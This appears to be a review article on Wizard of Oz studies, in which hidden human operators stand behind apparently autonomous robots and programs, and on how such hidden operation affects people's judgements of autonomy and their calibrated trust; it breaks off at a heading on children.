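# Hidden human operation and miscalibrated trust in apparently autonomous AI systems

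## What is hidden human operation, and when is trust in a machine well calibrated?

In hidden human operation, a person controls, advises or replaces a machine that seems to act alone, and the machine's users or the people responsible for judging it do not know about that person. The machine may be a robot, a car or a piece of software. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) have deliberately set up such arrangements for decades, and some commercial services also depend on staff whom customers never see. This matters because people decide how far to rely on a machine largely from what they have watched it do. If a hidden person was helping, observers credit the machine alone with what that person and the machine did together.

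An office calendar program from the early 1980s is a well-documented case of hidden human operation. J. F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University supported by IBM, asked people to type their appointments into a computer in ordinary English. Most had little or no experience with computers. Kelley sat in a separate room, where a screen showed him every keystroke. In the first round of sessions the program could not process language at all, so he supplied the answers himself. He told participants that he would be next door keeping an eye on the printout, but not that he might take part in the conversation. Kelley reported in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (1984) that no participant ever seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, even though some of his answers contained spelling mistakes.

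### Forms of hidden operation

An operator is the person who does the hidden work, whatever the employer calls the job. Operators' roles differ in who starts the intervention, whether the operator can act on the system or only advise it, and what share of the decisions the operator makes, from very few to all of them. The table is ordered roughly from the smallest share to the largest.

| Form | Who starts it | Act or advise | Share of decisions made by a person |
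|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance: advice or approval from a distance while the machine keeps control of its own movements | Usually the machine, by asking | Advise | Small, but often the hard cases |
| Human fallback: software does the job until it fails, then a person takes over | The software's error signal, or an operator who is watching | Act | Depends on how often the software fails |
| Scripted behaviour: actions or speech that someone wrote in advance and the machine plays back | The author, beforehand; sometimes an operator picks the moment | Act, within the script | Nearly all, though most of them before the session |
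| Teleoperation: direct control of movements or speech from a distance | The operator, continuously | Act | All of them, for the functions under control |
| Full substitution: a person does the whole job of the software | The user's request | Act | All |

Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance. Kelley's first round of sessions was full substitution. His second round was human fallback, because the program could handle some English by then and he stepped in only when it made mistakes.

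Scripted behaviour is the hardest item on the list to classify. *OpenWoZ* (Hoffman, 2016) describes software in which one button makes a robot wave at half speed and, half a second later, say "Hello". The operator chooses when to press the button, but someone set the speed, delay and word in advance. If a timer triggered the sequence instead, the session would have no operator, and the case would be at the very edge of the definition. It still belongs in the discussion because an onlooker can easily mistake the greeting for the robot's own response to a visitor.

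Real systems mix these forms. Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, point out that remote control can cover speech, movement, expression or gesture, each with its own degree of autonomy, so a robot may walk by itself while a person controls its speech. An experiment in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) combined several forms. Language models ran the main robot. Another language model checked for errors and wrote short summaries for a human experimenter, who alone could decide to take over. A second robot followed a script. The software thus advised a human who acted, which is the reverse of remote assistance.

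The share of decisions made by humans is hard to measure, so people tend to measure the intervention rate, which is how often operators step in per task, hour or mile. A low rate can be weak evidence of what the machine could have managed alone, because an operator who steps in once an hour may be making the only difficult decision of that hour.

The definition excludes reviewing logs after the event and data labelling, in which people mark up examples that software later learns from. Both can shape the next version of a system, but neither changes what the system does while someone is using it. Kelley was a hidden operator when he corrected the program's answer in the middle of a session, but a programmer when he added words to its dictionary after the participant had gone home. Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, make the same distinction. They doubt that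 a 2003 experiment, in which people coded audio and video recordings to imitate the sensors of a future device, counts as hidden operation in the usual sense, since nobody was producing output for the user in real time.

### The Wizard of Oz method

Most of the evidence on what people believe about such machines comes from Wizard of Oz studies, in which a concealed person, the wizard, produces behaviour that participants take for the machine's own. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the wizard turns out to be a man operating a device from behind a screen. Kelley coined the term around 1980 and recalls in a later essay, *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, that his laboratory had a curtain. The practice is somewhat older. Pettersson and Wik trace it to a 1971 trial of an airline ticket machine, where a human operator handled the communication with the booking system, and to work by Malhotra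 in 1975, in which managers typed questions to a "perfect" English-language computer system and an experimenter wrote the replies.

Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) used the method in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*. They had 25 people talk with a robotic head about ethical dilemmas, in three conversations of about five minutes each.

1. The researchers prepared a console, which is the wizard's set of controls. In two of the three versions it showed video of the participant and offered buttons for ready-made remarks such as agreeing, disagreeing or asking for an opinion. In the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke through the robot.
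2. They recruited five wizards, all with some experience of performing, and gave each an hour of practice. The wizards knew that participants would not know about them.
3. They kept the two sides apart. The robot stood in a soundproof room with no view of the control room, and the wizard left before the participant arrived and came back only once the participant had sat down with the robot.
4. They used a cover story. Participants heard that a different computer system would run the robot each time, and the researchers switched off the robot's projected face between conversations.
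5. At the end came the debriefing, in which the researchers revealed the human operator and let participants meet the wizard.

Designers go to this trouble because the method lets them test an interaction before the technology for it exists. Pettersson and Wik describe a 1983 experiment in which Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz studied whether office workers would put up with a dictation typewriter that could recognize only a limited vocabulary. No such machine was available, so a typist in the next room typed what people said, and the screen showed a row of Xs for any word outside the vocabulary.

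Kelley went further and used the wizard to build the product. He collected the messages from his first round, wrote a simple language processor to fit them, and then ran 15 more participants, stepping in when necessary. After each session he extended the program to cover whatever it had missed. New vocabulary stopped appearing after about ten sessions. He then stopped intervening and tested the program on six new people. It handled between 86% and 97% of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly he counted errors. Good, Whiteside and colleagues, who applied the procedure to electronic mail, similarly wrote that each round of changes should let the software handle more input without the "hidden operator".

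Human-robot interaction (HRI) researchers have mostly kept using a hidden human operator, or "wizard", without going on to replace that person with code. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) argues that the process is incomplete without this last step, and that robot researchers have largely lost sight of it. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) offers some support for this criticism. It reviewed 54 experiments published in the field's main venues between 2001 and 2011, and only 24.1% reported using the method as part of an iterative design process. As far as was reported, the rest used the wizard to run the experiment, not as a step toward an autonomous robot.

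### What wizard experiments measure

Riek's other figures are relevant to whether the results can be trusted. The wizard handled verbal processing in 72.2% of the experiments and non-verbal processing in 48.1%. In 90.7%, the researchers constrained what the wizard could produce, for example by supplying a fixed list of remarks, but only 11% constrained what the wizard could recognise. Two of the 54 experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand.

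The gap between 90.7% and 11% is the important one. Suppose a wizard has twenty buttons and a live microphone. The robot can say only twenty things, like a simple machine, but the wizard can understand a mumbled word, get a joke and notice that the participant has not finished speaking. No speech recogniser of the period could do that. The problem is hard to fix because a person cannot easily mishear the way a particular piece of software would.

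Miniota and colleagues came close to testing this directly. Two of their consoles had the same buttons and showed the wizard an automatic transcript of what the participant said, but one also let the wizard hear the participant. Adding the sound raised the robot's average rating from 2.78 to 3.29 on a five-point scale and its intelligence rating from 3.16 to 3.61. It also cut the silence before the robot's reply from 6.7 seconds to 2.7. The robot's own abilities had not changed. The experiment was small, with five wizards, and the robot's face and voice also varied between conversations, though in random order. Still, the effect is large enough to worry about, given that nine in ten experiments have no reported limit on what the wizard can perceive.

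Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009), in *The Oz of Wizard*, express the underlying limitation as a formula. The behaviour *b* of a whole system depends on the robots *r*, the humans *h* and the environment *e*:

*b* = *f*(*r*, *h*, *e*)

When an experimenter simulates the robot, *r* no longer describes anything a robot did, so the formula reduces to *b* = *f*(*h*, *e*). Such an experiment can show how people behave but does not measure how the robot behaves. The reduced formula also treats the wizard as a constant, although wizards get tired and improvise. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, in *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, compared three experiments and found that wizards' behaviour can vary enough to affect what participants experience. Because of this variation, the near absence of error measurement and training in Riek's sample matters.

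Many of these experiments may describe people talking to people through a robot. Nasir and colleagues list this among the standing criticisms of the method, along with the separate ethical objection that it deceives participants. In defence of the method, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg argued in a 1993 paper, summarised by Pettersson and Wik, that people adapt to the limits of whatever system they are using, so tests with real but poor systems never reveal what users would want from a good one. Another team of that time limited its wizard to a formal model of what the future software could do, which makes the simulation more faithful to that software but takes a lot of preparation.

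Which side is right depends on the claim. An experiment on how people treat machines needs participants who believe they are dealing with one, and a hidden wizard is a reasonable way to produce that belief. The same experiment is very weak evidence that any robot could have carried on the conversation by itself. Riek's percentages cover only what researchers reported, and a team may have trained its wizards without saying so. The sample also ends in 2011, and Miniota and colleagues, for example, describe their training and consoles in detail.

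Language models have begun to replace some human wizards. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) used language models to conduct persuasive conversations, arguing that large experiments with human wizards are often too costly or infeasible. It also proposes a procedure for finding a model's failures before any participant interacts with it. Such experiments no longer have a hidden person in them, but participants may still get a wrong idea of what the finished product will be able to do if it runs on something weaker.

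### Calibrated trust

Whether a wrong belief about a machine does harm depends on how people act on it. The standard terms for discussing this come from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because engaging it would take too long.

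Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and it can lead people to use the machine where it will fail. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of that capability and can lead people to reject a machine that would have served them well.

Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a machine improves from failing half the time to almost never failing, and a user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or a particular moment. A hidden operator makes both kinds of specificity difficult. Someone who forms a single opinion of the robot that walks by itself and talks through a person will be wrong about at least one of those functions. If the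 operator goes off shift at six, the robot's ability to converse drops then, with no outward sign.

Hidden operation also distorts the information on which people base their trust. Lee and See divide this information into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A concealed operator leaves users with a false account of the process. The performance record may be accurate, but it reflects the machine and the operator working together. A user who has seen fifty successes has good reason to expect another while the operator stays, but much less reason to expect one from the machine alone. Anyone who says that trust is well calibrated therefore has to specify what is being trusted, since a passenger may judge a transport service correctly but badly overrate the vehicle.

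A person can be wrong about who is acting or about what the machine can do alone, and the two mistakes are easy to confuse. Pettersson and Wik report a related distinction from two earlier researchers at their laboratory, who rated prototypes separately on how automatic they were and how automatic they appeared. The difference between those ratings captures an error about who is acting, but it does not measure the machine's competence, since a fully automatic system may still be bad at its job.

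The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overestimated what their automated navigation system could do, but they were right that no hidden person was operating it. The system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See describe this as a failure of misplaced trust.

The opposite happened towards the end of Kelley's second round. Participants still wrongly believed that no human stood between them and the program. Kelley was sitting there ready to step in, but by then he hardly needed to, so anyone who left the session thinking that the calendar program could cope with ordinary English was roughly right about the software.

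The managers in Malhotra's 1975 experiment made both mistakes. Few of them realised that the experimenter was writing the replies, and many were extremely impressed by the range of things the computer could do. When he told them afterwards, he corrected their belief about who had been answering. But because he had drawn partly on a database and partly on his own knowledge, they could not have worked out from this alone how much a computer could have done without him.

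## Can people tell whether a robot is acting alone?

Most of the people in Kelley's and Malhotra's experiments thought a person's replies came from a computer. These results suggest that perceived autonomy, meaning how far people believe a machine acts without human input, can easily exceed the machine's actual autonomy. But in both experiments the researchers hid the operator and gave participants little reason to suspect there was one. People might judge differently once it has occurred to them that a person could be involved.

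Hiding an operator can also take a lot of work. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) describes pilot sessions in which key presses and mouse clicks coincided with a robot's actions. The researchers added random clicks to mask the real ones, but participants still realized that someone might be controlling the robot. The team then built a silent, pocket-sized rubber remote control, and the researcher stayed away from the control computer during sessions, looked busy and stared at a phone. After that, no participant suspected an operator. The changes were to the operator's noise and posture, so the pilot participants had probably noticed the person in the room rather than anything odd about the robot.

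### A robot that announces its operator

Nasir and colleagues varied what people were told about who controlled a robot. They recruited 29 students and staff at a technical university in Lausanne to play three rounds of Connect 4, a game in which players try to line up four tokens in a grid, against a computer. A humanoid called QTrobot, run by a human operator in every session, advised each participant. Just before the game, the robot truthfully told 11 participants that a human was controlling it. It told nine others that it was fully autonomous and said nothing on the subject to the remaining nine.

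At the end, participants rated how autonomous they thought the robot had been, from 1 (entirely controlled by humans) to 5 (entirely autonomous). The researchers treated 1 and 2 as "controlled", 3 as "unsure", and 4 and 5 as "autonomous".

| What the robot said about itself | Participants | Judged it autonomous | Judged it controlled | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human is controlling it (true) | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
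| It is fully autonomous (false) | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 29 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

Twelve people overestimated the robot's autonomy, nine were right and eight were unsure. Of the 11 who heard the truth, only three judged the robot controlled, and another three judged it autonomous. The false announcement was no more persuasive. Nasir and colleagues suggest that people kept their preconceptions whatever the robot said.

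That may be so, but the groups are very small. A 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 29 runs from about 26% to 59%, and for 3 out of 11 from about 10% to 57%. The results are therefore compatible with an honest announcement convincing half of its listeners. Five of the 11 who heard the truth ended up unsure, compared with three of the other 18. The announcement may have made some listeners less certain without convincing them, or the difference may be due to chance.

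"Unsure" was also a reasonable answer, because software chose the robot's moves while a person handled the conversation. The operator took the recommended moves from a Connect 4 solver and passed them on through the robot. A participant who placed the robot halfway between controlled and autonomous was therefore fairly accurate. The operator also sat in a booth close behind the participant's chair, so some of the nine correct answers may have been based more on the booth than on the robot's behavior.

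Nasir and colleagues also measured how often participants followed the robot's advice. In the first round, the robot recommended the best moves against a weak opponent, so the participant won. In the second, it recommended second-best moves against a perfect opponent, so the participant lost. In the third, it gave the best advice again, and the opponent weakened after the fifth turn. In round two, people who had been falsely told that the robot was autonomous followed its advice less than people who had been told nothing (H = 3.756). In round three, people who had been told about the human operator followed the advice less than those told nothing (H = 3.691).

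The paper reports p = 0.05 for both results, but both fall just short of H = 3.84, the usual significance threshold for comparing two groups. Comparing three conditions in pairs over three rounds also allows nine comparisons. If the conditions had no real effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one crossed the threshold. With all three rounds combined, the conditions did not differ significantly.

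The clearest result came after the game, when the robot asked participants to prove that they were human, a "reverse Turing test". The researchers scored effort, giving no points for avoiding the question, one for a bare answer and two for any explanation. People who had heard that the robot was autonomous scored higher than people who had heard that a human was controlling it (H = 4.265, p = 0.039). This makes sense, since people have little reason to prove their humanity to another person who is listening. It also suggests that some participants had taken in the announcements, even though the final ratings hardly show it. Ratings of the robot's likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly, but with groups of nine and eleven, the study could have detected only a large difference.

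A more basic limitation is that nobody in the experiment met an autonomous robot. Suppose 41% of people call an operated robot autonomous. If 90% say the same of an autonomous robot, people can tell the two apart fairly well, but if only 41% do, they are guessing. An experiment needs sessions with both kinds of robot to separate people's ability to tell them apart from a general tendency to favour one answer.

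### Sensing an operator who is not there

People can also mistake an autonomous robot for one operated by a person. *Teleoperated or autonomous?* (2016) reports experiments in which people talked with an operator through a robot and then with an autonomous robot that looked identical. They tended to feel that they were still talking with the operator. This happened even when the first conversation was also automated, as long as participants believed a person was operating the robot.

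In an earlier experiment, reported in *Physical embodiment can produce robot operator's pseudo presence*, Tanaka, Nakanishi and Ishiguro (2015) told eight of 16 undergraduates that they would first talk to a remote person through a robot with a human-like face. In fact, a simple program controlled the robot's responses. When a participant had spoken for more than two seconds and then paused for 0.6 seconds, the robot nodded and played a short recorded sound of acknowledgement, chosen at random from three nods and two sounds. All eight participants believed that the remote person was listening.

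All 16 students then learned that the robot was autonomous and talked to it. They rated how strongly they felt as if their conversation partner was listening in the same room. The eight who had earlier "met" the remote person gave significantly higher ratings than the eight who had not (t(14) = 2.575, p < 0.05). When the same replies came from a loudspeaker with no robot, the earlier experience made no significant difference.

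The second half of this experiment measured how the students felt rather than what they believed. They had accepted that the robot was autonomous, so they were not mistaken in the way that Nasir's twelve were. A person can know that a voice is a recording and still feel less alone. In the first half, however, eight people wrongly believed that a human listener was producing responses that came from a timer. They had received a printed explanation and met the supposed partner beforehand, and each exchange lasted a single turn, so the program had few chances to go wrong.

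Tanaka, Yamashita and colleagues (2016), in *Blurring Autonomous and Teleoperated Produces the Feeling of Talking*, found that people's sense of an operator weakened if the conversation with the autonomous robot differed in quality from the earlier one. What people had been led to expect mattered a great deal, but the robot's performance also had some influence.

The researchers hoped to use the effect. In one of their examples, a remote caregiver talks through a robot to someone who lives alone, then lets the robot continue on its own while the person still feels the caregiver's presence. The person could easily believe that a human is paying attention when only software is, which is the reverse of the error that hidden human operation invites.

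### When a language model replaces the operator

Two recent experiments included both AI-controlled and human-controlled robots. In the first, *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, 2025), participants judged whether a language model or a person was controlling a robot during tasks that tested its perception and navigation. They could not reliably do better than chance. This is more direct evidence than Nasir's of whether people can tell, because AI really did control some of the robots. However, the experiment covered only one set-up and a few tasks, and a chance-level score does not by itself show whether participants tended to answer "AI" or "human".

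*Human perception in social tasks* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, 2026), the team's next experiment, compared a teleoperated robot with an autonomous one that used a language model and had no visual input. Human operators did better on tasks that required spatial awareness and reasoning about context, but participants viewed the language-model robot more favourably on tasks that demanded quick access to broad information. An observer who knew this could reasonably guess that a robot that answers any general-knowledge question at once but cannot say what is on the table probably has no human operator.

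This clue is unlikely to last. The robot was weak at spatial tasks partly because it had no camera input, and many newer models accept images. An operator with a search engine or a language model can also answer factual questions nearly as well as the software.

Voice is another clue that designers can remove. In *From automation to telepresence* (2025), by Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, participants who had learned that a robot was teleoperated strongly preferred the operator's own voice, because of its natural tone, fluency and faster responses. A synthetic voice can make an operated robot seem more like a machine, and a cloned human voice can make an AI-controlled robot seem more human. *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (2026) describes a humanoid that uses voice cloning and gives its human and AI controllers the same set of facial expressions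 and gestures. Such a system could hand parts of a conversation to AI while the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

Better models have also made it harder to infer from a robot's abilities that a person is operating it. In 1975, or even in 2012, an informed observer who watched a robot hold a fluent conversation could conclude that a person was involved, because no machine could do that. Fluent conversation is now poor evidence of whether a person is operating the robot, since both people and machines can produce it. This should lead more people to credit machines with operators' work, though none of these experiments tracked the same judgement over time.

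Many current systems are controlled partly by a person and partly by an AI. *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance*, by Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, covers 277 sessions in which a mobile robot guided visitors at an aquarium. In the human-operated sessions, the operator controlled everything. In the "AI-driven" sessions, the language model GPT-4o generated the replies, but an operator still controlled part of the robot. The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes other arrangements, including ones in which an experimenter approves a model's reply before the robot speaks. A visitor who called such a robot autonomous would be right that the model wrote the reply but would miss that a person had approved it.

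### Speech, movement and framing

If people cannot judge a robot's autonomy well from its behaviour, they must rely on something else. *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014) tested the effect of what people are told about a robot beforehand. In the third of its four studies, participants read about a humanoid robot called Robovie, which was helping a student named Matt design a rock garden. Some read that Robovie spoke, moved around the room and made eye contact by itself while an experimenter in a hidden room only monitored the recording. Others read that the experimenter controlled one, two or all three of those behaviours. Everyone then watched the same four-minute video, so any differences between the groups' responses came from the description.

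Gary recruited 320 adults online and analysed the answers of 303. One question was whether it seemed plausible that Robovie could work as a tour guide without a human operator.

| Behaviours described as the robot's own | Participants | Thought it could work without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, movement and gaze | 39 | 69.2% |
| Speech and movement | 38 | 57.9% |
| Speech | 38 | 44.7% |
| Movement and gaze | 37 | 37.8% |
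| Speech and gaze | 37 | 27.0% |
| Movement | 36 | 25.0% |
| Gaze | 38 | 15.8% |
| None | 40 | 15.0% |

Half of the people who read that the robot produced its own speech thought it could act alone, compared with 23% of those who read that the experimenter supplied it. For movement, the figures were 48% and 25%. For gaze, there was no real difference (38% and 36%). Speech and gaze together were less convincing than speech alone for no obvious reason, but the groups were small enough that this may be noise.

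Speech had the widest influence and was the only one of the three behaviours that affected how much agency, such as thinking and planning, participants attributed to Robovie. Average agency scores ranged from 2.27 to 2.58 in the four groups that credited the robot with its own speech, compared with 1.41 to 1.86 in the other four. Matt, the human, scored about 5. However, Robovie contributed to the rock garden mostly by talking, so movement and gaze may matter more when a robot is carrying boxes.

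Gary's question about whether the robot could work without an operator is valuable because it separates mistakes about who is acting from mistakes about what the robot can do alone. Participants already knew who was supposed to be acting. Among those who read that the experimenter controlled everything, 85% thought the robot needed an operator, as did 31% of those who read that it did everything itself. That 31% were more sceptical than the description they had read, which does not fit a simple account in which people overestimate robots.

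Gary's descriptions moved opinion by 54 percentage points from one extreme to the other, while the announcements in Nasir's experiment moved it very little. The studies asked different questions, but other differences probably mattered too. Gary's participants had to pass a test on who controlled what, and she excluded those who got it wrong at the end. They read a researcher's description, whereas Nasir's participants heard the claim from the robot and may have taken it as part of the act. Gary's participants also only watched a video.

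The last difference may be important. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, studied framing, which is how someone introduces a robot before people meet it. They measured mind perception, or how far people think that a robot can plan, feel and so on. This is related to perceived autonomy but not the same. They ran three experiments with a small humanoid called NAO:

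- In the first, 77 people saw a picture online with one of two descriptions, which gave the same facts but suggested more or less of a mind. The average rating was 2.79 out of 5 with the "high-mind" description and 2.14 with the other.
- In the second, 62 people watched videos. A version that nodded, waved, looked at the player and varied its phrases scored 2.39, and a plainer version scored 1.79.
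- In the third, 99 people sat down with the robot and played a puzzle game. The robot worked out the moves by itself and told the participant which disks to shift. Neither the description nor the behaviour had a significant effect. The averages were 2.50 and 2.31 for the two descriptions, and also 2.50 and 2.31 for the two styles of behaviour.

Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a single cue has less effect in a live encounter because people have so much other information. This would explain why a written description influenced Gary's viewers while a spoken one had little effect on people sitting beside QTrobot, but it is a guess made after seeing the results. A direct test of whether the effects were smaller in person than online was not significant for framing (p = 0.069) or for behaviour (p = 0.107). The second experiment also excluded 170 of its 232 respondents for failing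 attention checks. Still, results from online videos may not predict how visitors will judge a robot in a shopping centre.

### Scripted robots

A scripted robot can give a false impression even with no operator present. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) describes studies that present such robots as autonomous, although they respond the same way whatever the person does. Observers who believe that nobody is controlling the robot at that moment are correct, and can be mistaken only about what it can do.

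People do not always believe that a scripted robot is autonomous. In one online experiment, 200 participants, mostly students, watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper reciting a fixed text for about four minutes. Half heard a children's story about a mouse, and the rest heard an explanation of how robots work. In half of the videos, a visible cable ran from the robot, which the researchers expected to make it look less autonomous. Neither the cable nor the choice of text made a difference. All the groups rated the robot around 2 on average on a scale from 1 ("completely remote controlled") to 6 ("completely autonomous"). They also averaged around 2 on a scale that ran from seeing the robot as a device like a CD player to seeing it as the narrator of the story.

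So most viewers seem to have recognised the playback. The robot made no gestures with its words, and its voice was mechanical. Viewers may also have been rating the video, which is itself a recording. The first scale had no good rating for a robot reciting stored text, since such a robot is neither remote controlled nor making decisions. Someone who chose 2 may have meant only that the robot was not deciding anything.

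Tanaka's listening robot was hardly more sophisticated than Pepper, yet people took it for a human being. The instructions helped, but the robots also behaved differently. Pepper talked regardless of its audience, whereas Tanaka's robot nodded 0.6 seconds after the participant stopped speaking. Good timing may be enough to make fixed behaviour look like a response. If so, a scripted demonstration becomes much more convincing when someone offstage chooses when to start each line. An audience that cannot interrupt or ask its own questions has little chance of discovering that the demonstration is scripted.

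### How to measure the error

Experiments on this subject ask about autonomy in different ways, often with a single question. Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Toward RAPS*, propose a fuller measure, the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale. It has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). There are three statements for each of five components:

- **Sense:** for example, the robot can detect changes in its surroundings.
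- **Plan:** it can establish a course of action.
- **Act:** it can carry out its own actions.
- **Goal:** it can set goals for itself.
- **Control:** it can operate without direct human intervention.

Sousa Silva and colleagues tested the 15-item questionnaire on 76 people, who each played three games with a remote robot that collected resources for them. In one game, the robot asked the player which resource to collect next. In another, it proposed one and asked for a yes or no. In the third, it announced its choice. The average scores were 4.10, 4.43 and 4.86, respectively. Communication delays of 5 or 10 seconds had no clear effect. Answers to the 15 items were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha 0.928), but the researchers regard the validation as preliminary.

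Those games were based on the idea that a robot may ask questions it does not need answered, to keep its human partner alert. People then rate it as less able to plan and act than it is. A robot with a hidden operator produces the opposite error, and on this scale it might do so even when an observer correctly suspects the operator. Only three of the 15 statements concern outside control, so that observer could still rate the robot highly for sensing and planning, which the operator does very well. The average score would mix beliefs about who is acting with beliefs about what the machine can do, so it is better to report the control items separately.

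A scale of this kind can't measure error by itself, because error is the difference between a rating and the robot's actual autonomy. That actual autonomy also limits which errors are possible. Observers can't underestimate the autonomy of a robot that a person fully controls, and they can't overestimate the autonomy of a fully autonomous one. Because the field has relied so heavily on hidden operators, it was bound to find overestimation far more often than underestimation. Tanaka and colleagues set up a situation in which people could mistakenly imagine an operator, which is why they found people who did.

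These experiments support the claim that people overestimate the autonomy of operated robots, but they do not establish a general bias. The share of participants who made the mistake varied widely. Everyone made it in the experiment with the silent remote control, where nobody had a reason to suspect anything, compared with 12 out of 29 in Nasir's, where the robot raised the subject with most participants and all of them encountered it in a questionnaire. For robots that might be either operated or autonomous, the best evidence comes from Hriscu and colleagues, whose participants performed at chance level when trying to tell the two apart. That result does not show whether participants leaned towards one answer.

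Researchers know much less about how far people overestimate what a robot could do alone. Gary found that these beliefs change with how the robot is described, but she did not compare them with a test of what Robovie could do without help. This comparison is usually impossible in a Wizard of Oz study because the autonomous robot that participants think they are judging does not exist yet.

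## Does believing that a machine acts alone change how far people trust it?

Observers often misjudge whether a person is operating a robot, but this does little harm if they would treat the robot the same way regardless. To test whether the belief matters, researchers can keep a machine's behaviour the same and change only what they tell people about who controls it. Any difference in how people respond should then come from the belief. Several experiments have done this with robots and chat partners, but few measured trust. Most asked how intelligent, likeable or humanlike the machine seemed, and some recorded what people did.

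### One robot, two descriptions

In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues (2017) had 33 students and university employees teach a robot to rearrange a room. Participants arranged a miniature model of the room however they liked, then told the robot how to copy the arrangement with full-size boxes and towers of cans. An operator in a motion-tracking suit and a virtual-reality headset moved the robot, and a second person chose its few words, mostly "Okay", "Yes" and "No". The researchers told about half of the participants that the robot was autonomous and the rest that a human was controlling it. Every participant also taught a person in the room with them.

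| What participants heard about the robot | Average words used with the robot | Average words used with the person |
|---|---|---|
| It is autonomous | 73 | 87 |
| A human is controlling it | 205 | 102 |

The difference between 205 and 73 words was significant (p = 0.008). It shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for how complicated each arrangement was. People who knew about the operator used twice as many words with the robot as with the person in the room, so they were not simply talking to it as they would to a person. One participant gave the operator detailed commands, such as "Go forward point-two-five seconds", which take a lot of words. This group had also heard that the operator could make the robot say only a limited number of things, so some may have expected few questions and spelled everything out.

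Knowing about the operator did not clearly make people more confident in the robot, even though they had good reason to expect a robot controlled by a person to understand whatever a person would. Participants rated the robot's comprehension below that of the human learner (5.94 against 6.76 out of 7), and what they had heard about its control made no significant difference to this rating. Those who knew about the operator agreed more strongly that the robot could be conscious (4.38 against 3.06) and that it had followed their gaze (5.09 against 4.06). With about 16 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect on perceived competence.

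Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues (2007), in *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?*, reversed the usual deception by leading some students to believe that a person controlled Robovie, a robot that acted by itself. Robovie kept eye contact and a steady distance, dodged attempts to touch it, and reached for the person's hand after five idle seconds. The researchers showed 35 students a video explaining how the program worked, and 42 others a video in which an operator appeared to control the robot from a keyboard. After three minutes with the robot, the students heard that the next experiment was running late and that they could go on playing while they waited. The researchers timed how long they kept playing, up to 20 minutes.

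The students then said whether they had felt they were interacting with the robot itself or with a person behind it. Of the 77 students, 54 leaned towards the robot, and the other 23 leaned towards a person or chose the midpoint. The video made almost no difference. Those 23 included 31% of the students who had seen the operator and 29% of those who had seen the program explained.

What the students had heard about the robot did not affect how much 54 of them enjoyed it or how long they played. The other 23 enjoyed the robot more and played longer if they thought it was autonomous. Yamaoka and colleagues suggest that these students were curious about what a machine could do. That is plausible, but the researchers put the undecided students in this group to make the two groups closer in size. They also asked the question used to group the students only after the extra playing time, so enjoyment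 may have influenced the answers. Some students who sensed a person behind the autonomous robot said they meant the programmer, so they were not mistaken about who was operating it.

Yamaoka's team modeled their experiment on an earlier one by Yamamoto and Anzai, which found the opposite pattern with a computer word game. People who heard that their opponent was human enjoyed the game more and played longer. Perhaps a word game is more fun with company, while a robot that dodges a hand is fun partly because nobody is controlling it.

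Yamaoka's students rated the robot as more intelligent when they had been told it was autonomous (p = 0.001). Bennett and colleagues cite a similar result from Choi, Kim and Kwak, whose study used only a brief greeting. People seem to give a robot less credit when they think a person is doing the work. That would be correct in an ordinary Wizard of Oz study, where much of the intelligence is the operator's, but Yamaoka's robot produced all of its own behaviour, so students who believed a person was controlling it underrated what it could do alone.

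People's ratings of a robot can also describe its operator. Crowell (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, reports an experiment in which an experimenter read 99 students a story saying either that a robot had artificial intelligence and acted autonomously or that a human was controlling it from another room. The students then watched a video of the robot chatting with a student about college football. Those who had heard about the human ascribed more human social traits to the robot, both good ("friendly") and bad ("rude") (p = 0.02). *Anthropomorphism of Robots* suggests that they saw the robot as an interface and were describing the person behind it. The effect appeared on only one of the experiment's measures of humanlike traits, so it needs repeating. If this explanation is right, people who answer "How friendly is the robot?" may be rating either the robot or its operator, depending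 on what they have heard.

### Children who learn about the operator

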